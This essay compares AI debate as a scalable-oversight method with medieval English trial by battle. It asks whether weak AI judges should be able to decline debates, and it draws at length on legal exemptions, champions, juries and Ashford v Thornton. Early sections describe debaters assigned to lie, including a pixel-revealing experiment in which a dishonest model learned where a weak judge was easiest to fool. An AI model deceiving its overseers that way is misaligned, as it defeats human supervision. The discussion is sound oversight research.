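# Excusing the unequal from trial by battle, and letting weak AI judges decline debates

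## AI debate, trial by battle and the question of refusing a contest

AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a smaller model, and is usually worse than either debater at the task in dispute. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to train systems more capable than themselves.

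Trial by battle was a way of deciding lawsuits and accusations in England. The Normans introduced it after 1066 and Parliament abolished it in 1819. Two people fought in front of the justices, and whoever won the fight won the case. The law excused women, minors, people of sixty or more and the maimed, and it came to send their cases to a jury. AI debate in its original form does not let the judge decline, and the judge must name a winner even when the argument is far beyond its understanding. Should a judge that weak be free to decline?

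### Why overseers want help

Developers often train a model by having people rate what it does, which works as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They cannot perform others but can recognise when they are done well; Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. For a third kind of task, raters cannot judge even the finished product. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's plain-language announcement of the method, gives the examples of an agent working in computer security and another coordinating a large set of industrial robots. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about experiments from 2026, adds proposed experiments and long research plans.

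An obvious remedy is to have a second model point out flaws in the first one's work. But the second model can be wrong too, so someone must be able to answer it, and that answer may also be flawed. Debate lets the exchange continue until the judge can decide. Irving and colleagues compare it to Go. A novice shown a single move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, can't tell whether it is good. If a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two copies play to the end, the novice only has to count the score.

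### One debate from question to verdict

The basic protocol is a zero-sum game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, since neither has to defend a falsehood, though experimenters often assign one side to lie. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge, who might be told to reward whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the whole exchange and decides who won.

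Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Now Alaska looks right, until Bob points out that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge's feeling of certainty is not a reason to stop, because the judge here could have felt certain twice while missing a fact each time.

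The debaters in this exchange follow one line of argument instead of listing everything that bears on Alaska and Bali, and a debater who abandons that line (by suddenly proposing Hawaii, for example) loses. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the hope is that a single path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, is good evidence about the whole. The verdict serves as the reward during training. After training, the system can give its answer without holding a debate.

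AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. If the claim holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because an equally strong opponent will expose anything else.

They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Given only a question q, H can settle just the easy problems, the class P. If a model supplies an answer x and H merely checks it, the question becomes whether there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts. This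 gives the class NP, which contains P and is almost certainly much larger. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the first model wins only if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

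Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. She splits that half in two, he picks again, and for a range up to 2ⁿ they reach a single number after about n rounds. The judge could never have done the full count, but only has to add some figures and check whether that one number is prime. Irving and colleagues insist that this is only an analogy, since a human judge, unlike H, does not follow rules without error.

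Their one experiment used a small image classifier as the judge, which had to recognise handwritten digits and was deliberately limited to a few pixels. The debaters saw the whole digit. One argued for the true label, the other for a false label that it had to name in advance, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of six-pixel games and 85.2% of four-pixel games. Its win rate in the six-pixel game dropped to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a label beforehand. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the judge's errors on random pixels had no obvious pattern, so the liar had found where this judge was easiest to fool. The judge's task was also easier than that of a judge who cannot follow the debaters' reasoning, because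 it lacked only information and could use each pixel once it was shown.

### The judge may not be good enough

Irving and colleagues' theory implies a threshold of judging ability above which debate can work, and they do not know whether people are above it. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They also get lost. A debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied, might come down to whether one line follows from three others. The judge may be able to check that step without understanding the words in it, or one debater may slip in a line that only looks logical. In its announcement, OpenAI concedes that humans "might simply be poor judges", either because they are biased or because they are not smart enough even after the dispute has been reduced to its simplest facts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*,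 which sets out a research agenda for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, accordingly treats good human input as a separate requirement that debate does not supply.

The remedies Irving and colleagues list include majority votes of several judges, extra weight for the better ones, clearer instructions and practice. They also suggest that it may be enough to know which questions people cannot confidently judge. They do not develop this idea, but they explain why it matters: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

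They do develop a way for a debater to admit ignorance. Alice may say that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to rank, and the judge should reward her if she can defend that claim against Bob. The reward has to be balanced, since debate is useless if saying that nobody can know always wins. Overseers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might never notice when a debater should have done so and did not. This option is also only for debaters. The judge still has to decide whether Alice's plea succeeded, and a judge who cannot assess the original question may be equally unable to assess the plea.

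### Consultancy, critics and the capability gap

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied both in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using large language models in every role. Their judge could question the consultant, and as a baseline they also had the judge answer without help.

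For example, a small model might have to judge a larger model's function for finding the median of a list of numbers, which sorts the list and returns the item in the middle. Under consultancy, the larger model explains that the median is the middle value, and the judge sees nothing wrong and accepts the program. In a debate, a second large model acts as critic, the debater whose task is to assess or attack another model's proposed answer. The critic offers the list 1, 2, 3, 4, which has a median of 2.5, but the program returns 3. The judge only has to work through this example, without having to think of testing a list with an even number of items.

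The capability gap is how much better the debaters are than the judge at the task in dispute. If the large models, working alone, could tell a correct program from a faulty one 90 times in 100 and the small model 65 times, the gap would be 25 percentage points. Some gap is the reason for holding a debate, since a critic no better than the judge has little to offer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky (2026) found that debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models on code and logic tasks. Elasky adds that the judge must treat the critic's speech as a claim to verify. A judge who only records that the critic disagreed has two conflicting claims and no check on either. A judge may also be willing to verify but unable to. If the bug had been in how two processes share memory, the same small model might have found the critic's account and the reply to it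 equally plausible.

### Two English proceedings that could end in combat

The appeal of felony was a private criminal prosecution. As Klerman (2002) explains in *Women Prosecutors in Thirteenth-Century England*, to appeal a man was to accuse him of a crime, most often assault, homicide, theft or rape, not to ask one court to correct another's mistakes. The accuser, or appellor, was the victim or, after a killing, a relative. The accused was the appellee. The case began in the county court and was tried when the king's travelling justices arrived, every few years. An appellee who denied the charge could offer battle or "put himself upon the country", which meant accepting the verdict of a jury of neighbours. In combat, appellor and appellee fought in person. An appellee who lost but was still alive was hanged at once, while one who won, or held out until nightfall, went free. An appellor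 who gave up by crying "craven" lost the privileges of a freeman and owed the appellee damages. Many appeals never got that far. In Bedfordshire in 1227, Agnes, the widow of Thomas Brekaspere, accused Alan Parvus of killing her husband. Alan fled, ignored four summonses and became an outlaw.

In a land case begun by writ of right, the parties usually sent champions to fight for them. The claimant, or demandant, obtained this royal order to bring the landholder, or tenant, to court. Leeson (2011), in *Trial by Battle*, quotes a case from 1198 in which Matthew, son of William, claimed a wood and other land at Ellenthorpe and offered to prove his right by the body of his freeman Utling. The couple who held the land answered with their own champion, Hugh of Floketon. The demandant's champion was supposed to be a witness to the claim but was often a hired fighter, and in 1275 the judges gave up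 the pretence. The demandant's champion had to kill his opponent or make him cry "craven" before the stars came out, because the tenant won if the fight was undecided at nightfall. The losing party lost the land. The losing champion, if he survived, paid a £3 fine for perjury and could never again bear witness in another person's suit. Good champions were expensive. The Lincoln Record Society's *Trial by Battle* (1920) cites the chapter of Southwell, a church in Nottinghamshire, which in 1293 promised one more than £46 if a real battle took place. From 1179 the tenant could avoid battle by choosing the grand assize, Henry II's procedure in which twelve knights decided the case.

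The official reasoning for trial by battle was that God would give victory to the side in the right. Leeson, an economist, thinks the land battles were useful because they moved land to whoever valued it enough to hire the better champion, though that person was not necessarily the rightful owner. The MP who moved the bill to abolish both appeals of felony and battle over land told the Commons that the absurdity of the land battles was too apparent to need further comment, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

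### What it means to decline

Comparing AI debate with trial by battle helps in thinking about design. English lawyers had to settle who could refuse a contest, on what grounds, and what happened to the case afterwards, and anyone who lets an AI judge decline a debate has to settle the same things. Medieval practice proves nothing about AI, since plea rolls can't show whether a small language model can identify debates it is unable to judge. The mismatch in combat was also between the two fighters, whereas Irving and colleagues want the debaters evenly matched, and the weak party is the judge.

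A judge can decline to give a verdict in several ways. The small model that cannot assess the program can refuse the case, so that nobody rules on the program and, if the debate was part of training, neither debater earns a reward from it. It can defer by handing the same debate to another judge, such as a larger model or a programmer with a few hours to spare. Or it can switch to another procedure, such as having someone run the program on a thousand lists with known medians. An excused appellor whose case went to a jury had switched procedures in this way.

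The choice matters because each option has different drawbacks. Refusing lowers coverage, the share of cases in which the judge gives a verdict, and the cases that drop out are likely to be the hard ones for which overseers wanted debate. Deferring requires a better judge, who is presumably scarce or expensive, or the weak one would not have the job. Switching requires another procedure for deciding the case, which may be easy to find for a function that computes medians but may not exist for a long research plan.

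## Who could refuse to fight, and on what grounds

In an appeal of felony, the right to refuse combat belonged almost entirely to the accuser. The fullest list of exemptions is in Blackstone's *Of Trial, and Conviction* (1769), chapter 27 of the fourth book of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*. An accuser who was a woman, a priest, a minor, sixty years old, lame or blind could decline the accused's offer of battle and make him face a jury, as could a peer or a citizen of London. The accused had less need of an exemption because he chose between battle and a jury. Without the exemptions, a strong man could have chosen combat because his accuser was weak.

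### The rules in three law books

The oldest of the main texts is *Glanvill*, a treatise of about 1188 named after Henry II's chief justice. Its list of exemptions is shorter than Blackstone's. In John Beames's translation, published by Project Gutenberg, the accuser may decline battle if he is at least sixty or if the court finds that he is maimed. The accused must then clear himself by the ordeal, with hot iron if he is a free man and water if he is a peasant. Women are not on the list, and they could seldom accuse anyone. A woman could accuse a man of killing her husband, if she had seen it, or of injuring her own body. The accused could then go to the ordeal or "abide by the Woman's proof", and *Glanvill* does not mention combat as an option.

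The treatise called *Bracton* dates from the thirteenth century, when juries had replaced the ordeal. According to the text in Harvard Law School Library's *Bracton Online*, the court must not choose between battle and a jury for the accused. A man who says he will do whichever the court decides gives up his choice, and one who refuses both is practically convicted.

*Bracton* also lets an accused man who has chosen battle avoid it if he is over age. This is a limited concession, since he could have asked for a jury at the start. He could change his mind only once, and *Bracton* says that the court would not hear him if he then wanted to fight after all.

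Female accusers did not offer to fight. A man offered to prove his accusation by his body, but in *Bracton*'s wording for an appeal of rape, the woman offers proof "as the king's court may award". The accused therefore knew from the accusation that she was not offering combat.

In *Bracton*, a boy can start an appeal, but the case has to wait until he comes of age. Blackstone instead lets him refuse battle and have a jury. Waiting made some sense for a boy of fifteen, who would be a better fighter in six years, but none for a man of sixty or one without a hand. *Bracton* treats short illnesses similarly. A kinsman or friend could pursue the appeal for a sick accuser, but had to hand it back once the accuser recovered.

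Not everybody on Blackstone's list was weak. He gives no reason for excusing priests, but the Church forbade its clergy to shed blood. Peers could refuse because of their dignity, although many medieval peers had trained for war since childhood. A special charter excused Londoners, and he supposes it was granted "because fighting seems foreign to their education and employment".

That last reason does sound like a claim to be unfit for combat, but Blackstone was explaining a privilege more than six hundred years old. People in *Bracton*'s time already considered it old. *Angevin Reform of the Appeal of Felony* (1995), an article on criminal procedure under Henry II, dates the Londoners' exemption to before about 1135. It covered strong young Londoners as well as elderly ones, while villagers with no more training had to fight. Newcastle's charter from the same period banned combat between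 the town's burgesses, except on charges of treason, and had them swear oaths instead. Both men in such a case were townsmen, so the ban can hardly have been meant to protect the weaker side.

### How an accuser refused

In Blackstone's sample case, John accuses Thomas of murdering John's father, William. Thomas pleads not guilty, throws down his glove and declares that he will defend himself with his body.

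Some wrongs are too trivial for a duel, so in *Bracton* the justice must first examine the accusation, even when both men are eager to fight. If the charge is wounding, the accuser must state how long and deep the wound was, and whether it was a wound or only a scratch.

If the accusation was serious enough, John could take up the glove and reply that he was ready to prove his case "body for body". Or he could plead an exemption, which Blackstone calls a counterplea. If he said he was sixty-two and the court was satisfied that this was true, Thomas lost the option of battle and had to be tried by a jury ("put himself upon the country"). If John accepted the challenge, each man took the other by the hand. Thomas swore that he had not killed William, and John swore that Thomas was a perjurer. Both also swore that they were not using amulets or sorcery, and then they fought with batons.

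A man who wanted to refuse battle had to do so before he accepted it. In *Glanvill*, once the two sides have waged battle, or formally committed themselves to it, a man who backs out counts as beaten. If several people had brought appeals over the same deed and one became unfit to fight through no fault of his own, *Bracton* lets the next accuser take his place. If none of them could fight, the appeal failed, though the king could still prosecute. So an accuser who broke his arm after accepting battle might have no case left, though he could have had a jury if he had broken it before.

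### What counted as maiming

Maiming, or mayhem, covered only some serious injuries. In *Glanvill* it means a broken bone or an injury to the head. *Bracton* has a longer definition, which the legal historian Gwen Seabourne quotes in *Considering the appeal of mayhem* (2021). It includes a severed hand, foot or finger, crippled sinews, fingers left crooked and a gouged-out eye. All these injuries leave a man less able to defend himself than before.

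Some of the distinctions look odd now. Losing a front tooth counted as mayhem but losing a molar did not, because front teeth "are of great assistance in winning a fight". This may have been meant literally, as Seabourne knows of an account of a late medieval judicial combat that involved biting. Blackstone excludes the loss of an ear or nose because it disfigures a man without weakening him.

Mayhem was a crime as well as an excuse, so a victim who brought an appeal over it could cite the same wound as his reason for not fighting the man who gave it to him. In these prosecutions, the courts do not seem to have looked strictly at whether the wound reduced the victim's ability to fight. Seabourne cites a case from 1407 in which a husband and wife sued over damage to a finger on the wife's left hand, and she has found many other finger injuries in the records. Her cases are claims for compensation,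 not pleas to avoid combat, but they give reason to doubt that the courts applied the treatises' definitions exactly.

Age and injury were practical grounds for refusing to fight because a court could check them without knowing anything about the alleged crime. An injured man could show the court his injury. Boston University School of Law's index of medieval law reports lists a mayhem case about a broken leg bone under "Showing To The Court".

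The justices first judged age by appearance. *Bracton* describes how they did this with heirs who had to be adults to claim land. If an heir had a beard or was very tall, the justices could presume that he was of full age, and nobody could dispute their decision. If they were unsure, they called twelve men, some of them his relatives, to say on oath whether he had reached twenty-one. The justices presumably handled claims to be over sixty in much the same way, but there were no birth registers, so the man and his neighbours may not have known exactly what year he was born.

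A court also never had to compare the two fighters. A fit man of sixty could refuse to fight even a sickly opponent, while a sickly man of fifty could not refuse, however strong the man he had accused. This made the rule easy to apply and fairly hard to cheat, since few people would maim themselves to avoid a fight. But the court never measured the inequality that made combat unfair.

### When guilt was already plain

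An accuser who was young, male and healthy could still refuse battle if the accused man's guilt was obvious. Blackstone's examples are a thief caught "with the mainour", meaning with the stolen goods on him, and a murderer found in the room with a bloody knife. He thinks it unreasonable for an innocent man to stake his life against someone "already half-convicted". A fight could also acquit an obviously guilty man if he fought well.

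*Bracton* is harsher than Blackstone, whose half-convicted man loses only the chance to fight. In *Bracton*, a man cannot deny the killing at all if he was caught over the body with his knife dripping blood, fled from the body, or confessed to an official whose word the court treats as conclusive. This holds even if no accuser comes forward.

A bad reputation was not enough. *Bracton* warns that public outcry is often unfounded. It advises judges to ask jurors who told them a rumour, then to question that person, and so on, since the trail may end with "some low and worthless fellow". A lord might also accuse his tenant out of greed for the tenant's land.

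This ground was harder to apply than the others because the court had to consider the evidence. That took little effort when a man was holding the stolen goods, but when the evidence was circumstantial, deciding whether guilt was plain came close to holding the trial. A comparable rule for AI debate would also be easiest to use where it mattered least. Nobody needs a critic to argue that a program is faulty if it crashes as soon as someone runs it, but most disputed programs have less obvious faults.

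### Champions as the other remedy

A court could deal with an unequal fight by excusing the weaker party or by letting someone else fight in their place. William the Conqueror used both methods in his *Ordinance Concerning Trials*, which dealt with disputes between the English and the French who had come over with him. An Englishman challenged to combat by a Frenchman could choose the ordeal of hot iron instead. If he was too infirm to fight, he was to find "a lawful champion".

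Later law did not allow the parties to an appeal of felony to send substitutes. Blackstone presents this as the reason a woman or a man of sixty could refuse to fight.

In land cases, by contrast, champions fought in place of the parties. *Battel*, an entry in the 1842 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, gives two reasons for this. First, a lawsuit over land ended if one of the parties died, so a fatal fight between claimant and landholder would have left the court unable to award the land to anyone. Second, nobody could claim an exemption, since even a widow of eighty could send a man who was a match for a knight.

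As written, the rule that a claimant's champion had to be a witness was strict. According to another translation of *Glanvill*, by G. D. G. Hall, which the Ames Foundation includes in *The Age of Property*, the claimant could not fight for himself. He had to rely on a free man who had seen and heard the facts, or whose dying father had told him to prove them. The landholder could fight in person or send someone suitable. The claimant could name several witnesses, but only one of them could wage battle, and once he had done so the claimant could not exchange him for a better fighter. But a champion's son could take his place, and if the champion died a natural death, the claimant could produce another witness.

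An honest claimant therefore had to rely on his real witnesses to fight, even if they were old or clumsy. A richer, less honest one could hire a professional and have him pretend to be a witness. According to *Glanvill*, the other party could object that the champion had taken money and offer to prove it by another fight, either in person or through someone who had seen the payment. If the champion lost, the man who had hired him lost the whole case. But a more skilled champion was more likely to win this fight too, even if he had been paid.

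Hall notes that professional champions became common and gave trial by battle a bad name. Champions removed the disadvantage of being old or maimed, but they put the poor at a disadvantage, because a party who could not afford a good champion had to send a worse fighter or give up.

As a third remedy, the Crown occasionally trained the fighter. An approver was a confessed felon who could save his life by accusing other criminals and convicting them, often in combat. *Angevin Reform of the Appeal of Felony* reports from the royal accounts that the king's officials hired instructors in 1180–81 to teach approvers in Surrey, probably seven men, how to fight. Six approvers in London fought thirteen duels between them in 1187–88. The king had a motive for helping approvers, since every duel they won convicted a felon.

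### Ashford v Thornton

Courts had not held a trial by battle for centuries when they last tested the exemptions. On the morning of 27 May 1817, workmen found the body of Mary Ashford, a servant of about twenty, in a flooded pit near Erdington in Warwickshire. She had left a dance the night before with Abraham Thornton, a builder's son. He admitted having sex with her and being with her until four in the morning.

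At Thornton's trial for murder, two factory workers testified that his shoes matched footprints near the pit, but they admitted that heavy rain had fallen before they compared them. Eleven defence witnesses supported his alibi. The defence reckoned that he would have had at most eleven minutes to chase Mary, rape her, kill her and travel three miles. The jury acquitted him in six minutes.

Much of the public still thought Thornton was guilty. A local solicitor persuaded Mary's brother William to bring an appeal of murder, which the law allowed despite the acquittal. William was about twenty-two and short, while Thornton was about two years older and heavily built. The magistrate acting as William's solicitor saw no difficulty until he learned that Thornton might demand battle. He then wrote to his clerk that "our poor little Knight" could never fight such an opponent.

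Thornton demanded trial by battle on 17 November 1817. Before a packed Westminster Hall, he pleaded not guilty, put on one leather gauntlet and threw down its pair for William to pick up. His barrister said he had advised this because prejudice against Thornton made a fair jury impossible. The fear was reasonable, as people were selling pamphlets and poems about Thornton's guilt even before the first trial. Demanding battle was also a good way to end the case, since William could not hope to win the fight.

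William's barrister objected that his client was young and lacked the strength to fight. Neither fact excused William, because he was an adult man with all his limbs, was not a priest or a peer, and came from Warwickshire, not London. The barrister also protested that Thornton, having murdered William's sister, should not be allowed to try to murder William too. Lord Ellenborough, the Lord Chief Justice, replied that combat was the law of England and that "we must not call it murder".

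The only remaining ground for refusing battle was that Thornton was plainly guilty. William's side argued that the evidence was so overwhelming that Thornton had lost his right to battle, while Thornton's side could point to his alibi. On 16 April 1818 all four judges upheld Thornton's right because the evidence was not strong enough to take it away. William declined to fight. Four days later he told the court he wanted no further proceedings, and Thornton went free.

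The entry in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* wrongly says that the judges disallowed the appeal because of William's youth or his obvious inability to fight. The mistake is understandable, since a reader who knew that the law excused weak accusers would expect it to have excused William.

The rule did not prevent mismatched fights, because it was based on what kind of person the accuser was, not on how he compared with the man he would have to fight. Two healthy adults can still be hopelessly mismatched. The judges could have done better only by comparing the two men's strength, which would have given any accuser who preferred a jury good reason to look feeble. A rule that let AI judges below a certain size decline debates would have a similar gap. A large judge would have to give a verdict even when the debaters were far more capable, and a small one could refuse a dispute it was able to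 settle, such as one about a ten-line program.

William's defeat was not necessarily a miscarriage of justice, because Thornton may well have been innocent, and a second jury might have hanged him after months of hostile newspaper coverage. But the exemptions still failed to give an overmatched accuser a hearing.

Parliament responded with an Act of 22 June 1819 that abolished appeals of murder, treason and other felonies, as well as trial by battle in land cases, rather than adding short men to the list of people who could refuse to fight. The preamble describes the appeals as "oppressive" and battle as "a mode of trial unfit to be used".

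## How a jury took the place of combat

If William Ashford had been sixty or had lost a hand, he could have had a jury decide his case against Abraham Thornton. Medieval courts could not always offer a jury. In 1179, Henry II let landholders ask for one, but people accused of crimes could not count on one until about 1220. Combat remained lawful alongside juries for another six hundred years.

### The grand assize from start to finish

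A land case was well under way before the tenant had to choose between battle and the grand assize. In *Glanvill*, the demandant first sets out his claim and names the free man who will fight to prove it. The tenant says only after this whether he will fight or put himself upon the assize.

One of the sample writs in the Ames Foundation's text of *Glanvill* concerns a quarrel over rent. The tenant, M., admits that he owes his lord, N., eight shillings a year. N. says that M. also owes another two shillings, about six gallons of honey and two "sticks" of eels (roughly fifty), and is suing him in N.'s own court. If M. chooses the assize, he buys a writ of peace, in which the king tells the sheriff to stop N. from hearing the case there.

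N. then has to restart the case with another writ, which tells the sheriff to summon four knights from the neighbourhood. These four swear an oath and choose the twelve knights who know most about the dispute. M. can object to any of the twelve for the same reasons that a church court would accept for rejecting a witness. If he stays away, the four choose extra knights so that enough will remain after his objections. The twelve inspect the land, come to court and swear what M. owes. In a dispute over the land itself, they would swear which side had the greater right to it. M. cannot delay the case by failing to turn up that day, and the verdict is final.

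A demandant who wanted battle instead of the assize had to give a reason. One such reason was that he and the tenant shared the ancestor from whom the land had come. The court asked their relatives whether this was true, and if the relatives disagreed, it asked the neighbours. If it was true, the court decided which of the two was the nearer heir. If it was false, the demandant lost the case for trying to obstruct the assize.

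### The tenant's choice

Once the tenant had waged battle, he had to defend the land that way, even if the fight was months away. The writ of peace has the same limit, since it stops the lord's court from hearing the case "unless battle has already been waged". A demandant who had accepted the assize in court could not change his mind either.

*Glanvill* gives no reason for this rule, but without it tenants would have waged battle, found out how good the other champion was, and switched to the assize if they didn't like what they learned. They would have had plenty of time, because after waging battle a tenant could make three more excuses for not coming to court, and his champion another three. The same rule would be awkward for an AI judge, which may not discover that it can't follow a debate until it has read half of it.

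Only the tenant could choose between battle and the assize. A tenant with a poor title and an excellent champion could choose battle, and a claimant whose only witness was a clumsy fighter then had to send him to fight. The assize protected landholders against stronger claimants, but it did not help a weak claimant whose opponent wanted to fight.

### Twelve knights or one champion

*Glanvill* describes the assize as a gift from the king to his people that spares them sudden death and the lasting disgrace of having cried "craven". It is also quicker than battle, because the parties can make fewer excuses for not appearing, and this saves the poor money. Justice "is seldom arrived at by battle even after many and long delays". A battle relies on the testimony of one witness, the champion, while the assize needs the oaths of at least twelve men.

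The claim about speed is the least convincing. Five chapters later, *Glanvill* concedes that a tenant could make three excuses when the court met to choose the twelve, then the four knights could make theirs, and then the tenant could start again. A new rule let the knights choose the twelve in his absence. Even so, Hall, the translator, calls the procedure "cumbersome and slow" and is not surprised that newer, simpler actions with juries proved popular.

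The argument from numbers is better, but only if the twelve knights know something. If they have all heard the same rumour, they are not much more reliable than one knight.

### Knights who did not know

According to *Glanvill*, a knight had to have seen or heard the facts himself, or to have learned them from his father in circumstances that obliged him to believe them. If all twelve knights said on oath that they did not know the truth, the court sent for others. If only some of them knew, it replaced the rest. If they disagreed, it added more knights until at least twelve supported the same side. If the neighbourhood was divided, the result could presumably depend on which knights the court happened to call next.

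A knight who confessed to perjury in the assize, or was convicted of it, lost all his movable goods to the king and spent at least a year in prison. He kept his land but could never be a witness again. The chapter heading in *Glanvill* refers to people who "swear rashly", but the text below it is about false oaths, so it is unclear whether a knight could be convicted for an honest mistake. A knight who was unsure had a good reason to say so, because *Glanvill* mentions no penalty for admitting ignorance.

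Of the English rules, the one that let a knight step aside is the closest to letting an AI judge decline, because the knight was one of the people deciding the case, while the women and old men who could refuse combat were parties to it. But the knight only lacked a fact, which a neighbor might know. If a small model can't follow an argument about how two processes share memory, another small model probably can't either.

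*Glanvill* raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the court searches the whole county and cannot find twelve knights who know the truth. If the tenant wins by default, the demandant loses whatever right he had. But there may be two or three lawful men, of an age to fight, who say that they witnessed the facts. *Glanvill* leaves open whether one of them may prove the claim by battle. Battle was still the obvious thing to try when the assize failed, even though tenants chose the assize to avoid it.

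### The end of the ordeal

In criminal cases, the usual alternative to combat was the ordeal of hot iron or water. The king's courts also used the ordeal when no private accuser had come forward. Under the Assize of Clarendon of 1166, which the Ames Foundation also reprints, twelve men from each hundred (a district within a county) and four from each village named on oath anyone they suspected of robbery, murder or theft. The suspect then went to the ordeal of water, in which floating was taken as a sign of guilt. From 1176, under the Assize of Northampton, a man who failed the ordeal lost his right hand and a foot and had to leave the kingdom.

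Henry II did not entirely trust the ordeal. A man who passed it but had a bad enough reputation still had to go into exile, within eight days under the rules of 1166 and within forty under those of 1176. So the neighbours' opinion already decided the fate of some of the people the ordeal had cleared.

In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a gathering of Church leaders in Rome, forbade priests to take part in ordeals. Without priests to bless the water and the iron, the courts needed another way to try suspects. *A Crossroads in Criminal Procedure* (Kamali and Green, 2018) dates the English criminal trial jury to about 1220. The courts already used juries to name suspects and to help coroners look into deaths, so asking jurors whether a suspect was guilty was a fairly small change.

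*The Origins, Early History and Evolution of the English Criminal Trial Jury* describes the early jury as largely self-informing, meaning that jurors relied on what they already knew or could find out rather than on evidence presented to them. Some of them had helped to accuse the man they were now trying, and he could not object to them until a statute allowed it in the mid-fourteenth century. Kamali and Green ask how far verdicts depended on knowledge of the crime, and how far on rumour, reputation or the expectation that the man would offend again. They warn that some of these questions may have no answer.

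### The writ of life and limb

A man facing an appeal of felony normally had to fight his accuser. Losing could be terrible even for those who survived. The Magna Carta Project, a scholarly commentary on the charter, mentions a man named Ralph who was blinded as punishment for losing a duel in the 1170s. He is known only because St William of York was supposed to have restored his sight.

By the early 1190s, and possibly the late 1170s, an accused man could claim that his accuser was acting out of hatred and spite (*de odio et atia*) and pay the king for a writ that ordered twelve jurors to investigate. If they agreed with him, there was no duel.

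Under the writ, jurors often had to decide whether the accused was guilty or his accuser was acting from spite, but many juries addressed only his guilt. In Lincolnshire in 1206, a couple accused three men of killing their son Walter. He had in fact fallen out of a boat while travelling with the three men and drowned in the River Witham. The men paid £2 for an inquest, and the jury cleared them because the parents had not seen Walter die, without mentioning spite.

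Asking for a jury could also go badly for the accused. In 1201 a Hertfordshire jury was asked whether Richard le Frere's accuser had acted only out of hatred, and it replied that it believed Richard was guilty of the robbery. Two years later Robert de Waterville bought an inquest into an accusation by Henry Engaine, a neighbour with whom he had a property dispute. The jurors had good reason to suspect a grudge, but they found no malice.

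McKechnie (2015), in *The Concise Magna Carta*, an abridged reprint of a 1914 edition, says that every man accused of murder was soon routinely alleging malice, whether he was guilty or not. The writ began as protection against false accusers but became a general way to avoid combat. Unlike the exemptions for accusers, it did not depend on age or injury, so a strong young man could have it if he could afford it.

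The price of an inquest was often half a mark (6s. 8d.), but in 1207 John de Daiville agreed to pay fifty marks, a hundred times as much. The court could also refuse the money. In 1201 William Gramaticus offered £5 for an inquest, then ten marks (£6 13s. 4d.), but the court turned him down and ordered a duel. He eventually got permission to settle with his accuser, but had to pay £100 for it. King John, who reigned at the time, seems to have enjoyed watching combats.

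Chapter 36 of Magna Carta, which the barons forced on John in 1215, forbade anyone to charge for the writ and promised that "freely it shall be granted, and never denied". McKechnie takes this literally and thinks that later kings kept the promise. The Magna Carta Project thinks the barons more probably wanted a standard fee of sixpence, so that men whose lives were at stake would not have to haggle over the price. It knows of no case in which a court held an inquest for nothing because the accused was poor. But in a shorter commentary, the Project also concludes that the chapter did what its drafters wanted, and that people who risked life or limb in a royal court could have a jury if they asked for one.

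By the time of *Bracton*, an accused man could choose between battle and a jury without buying the writ. People now used it mainly to get suspected killers released from prison on bail until trial.

Unlike a verdict of the grand assize, an acquittal did not necessarily end a criminal case. By July 1198 the widow and brother of Richard of Glendon, in Northamptonshire, had accused another Richard, son of Henry, of killing him. Several inquests cleared the accused man. The widow tried again in 1200, saying that she herself had pulled the axe out of her husband's head. In 1207 the dead man's son took over the accusation. Richard son of Henry replied that juries had already acquitted him five times, and offered fifteen marks for yet another inquest. No jury had upheld the charge when the case ended in 1208, at least ten years after it began, with a settlement in which the accused man gave the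 dead man's son some land.

### Refusing a jury

A jury could try an accused man only if he agreed to jury trial, known as putting himself upon the country, and at first the courts had no settled way of dealing with someone who refused. *Judicial Records (1220-83)*, a collection of translated court rolls, contains two early cases. In one, from 1220, officials had caught Thomas of Lyminge with a band of robbers at St Albans, and he would not accept a jury. He had already confessed to robbery in the abbot's court and had nobody to vouch for him, so the justices ordered him hanged without a jury trial.

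A year later Thomas, son of Hubert, was accused of killing Robert Wood and refused a jury. The justices asked twelve jurors about him anyway, and all twelve said he was guilty. The justices then asked twenty-four knights, who said the same, and Thomas was hanged. They presumably added the knights to make up for his lack of consent.

Later judges were less willing to hold a jury trial without the defendant's consent. A statute of 1275 sent notorious felons who refused a jury to a harsh prison, and this developed into the practice of pressing them under heavy weights until they consented or died. Some preferred to die, since a man who died without a conviction could still leave his land to his heirs. In theory everyone who faced a jury had agreed to it, but by then consent meant little because those who refused could be pressed to death.

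### Juries and combat side by side

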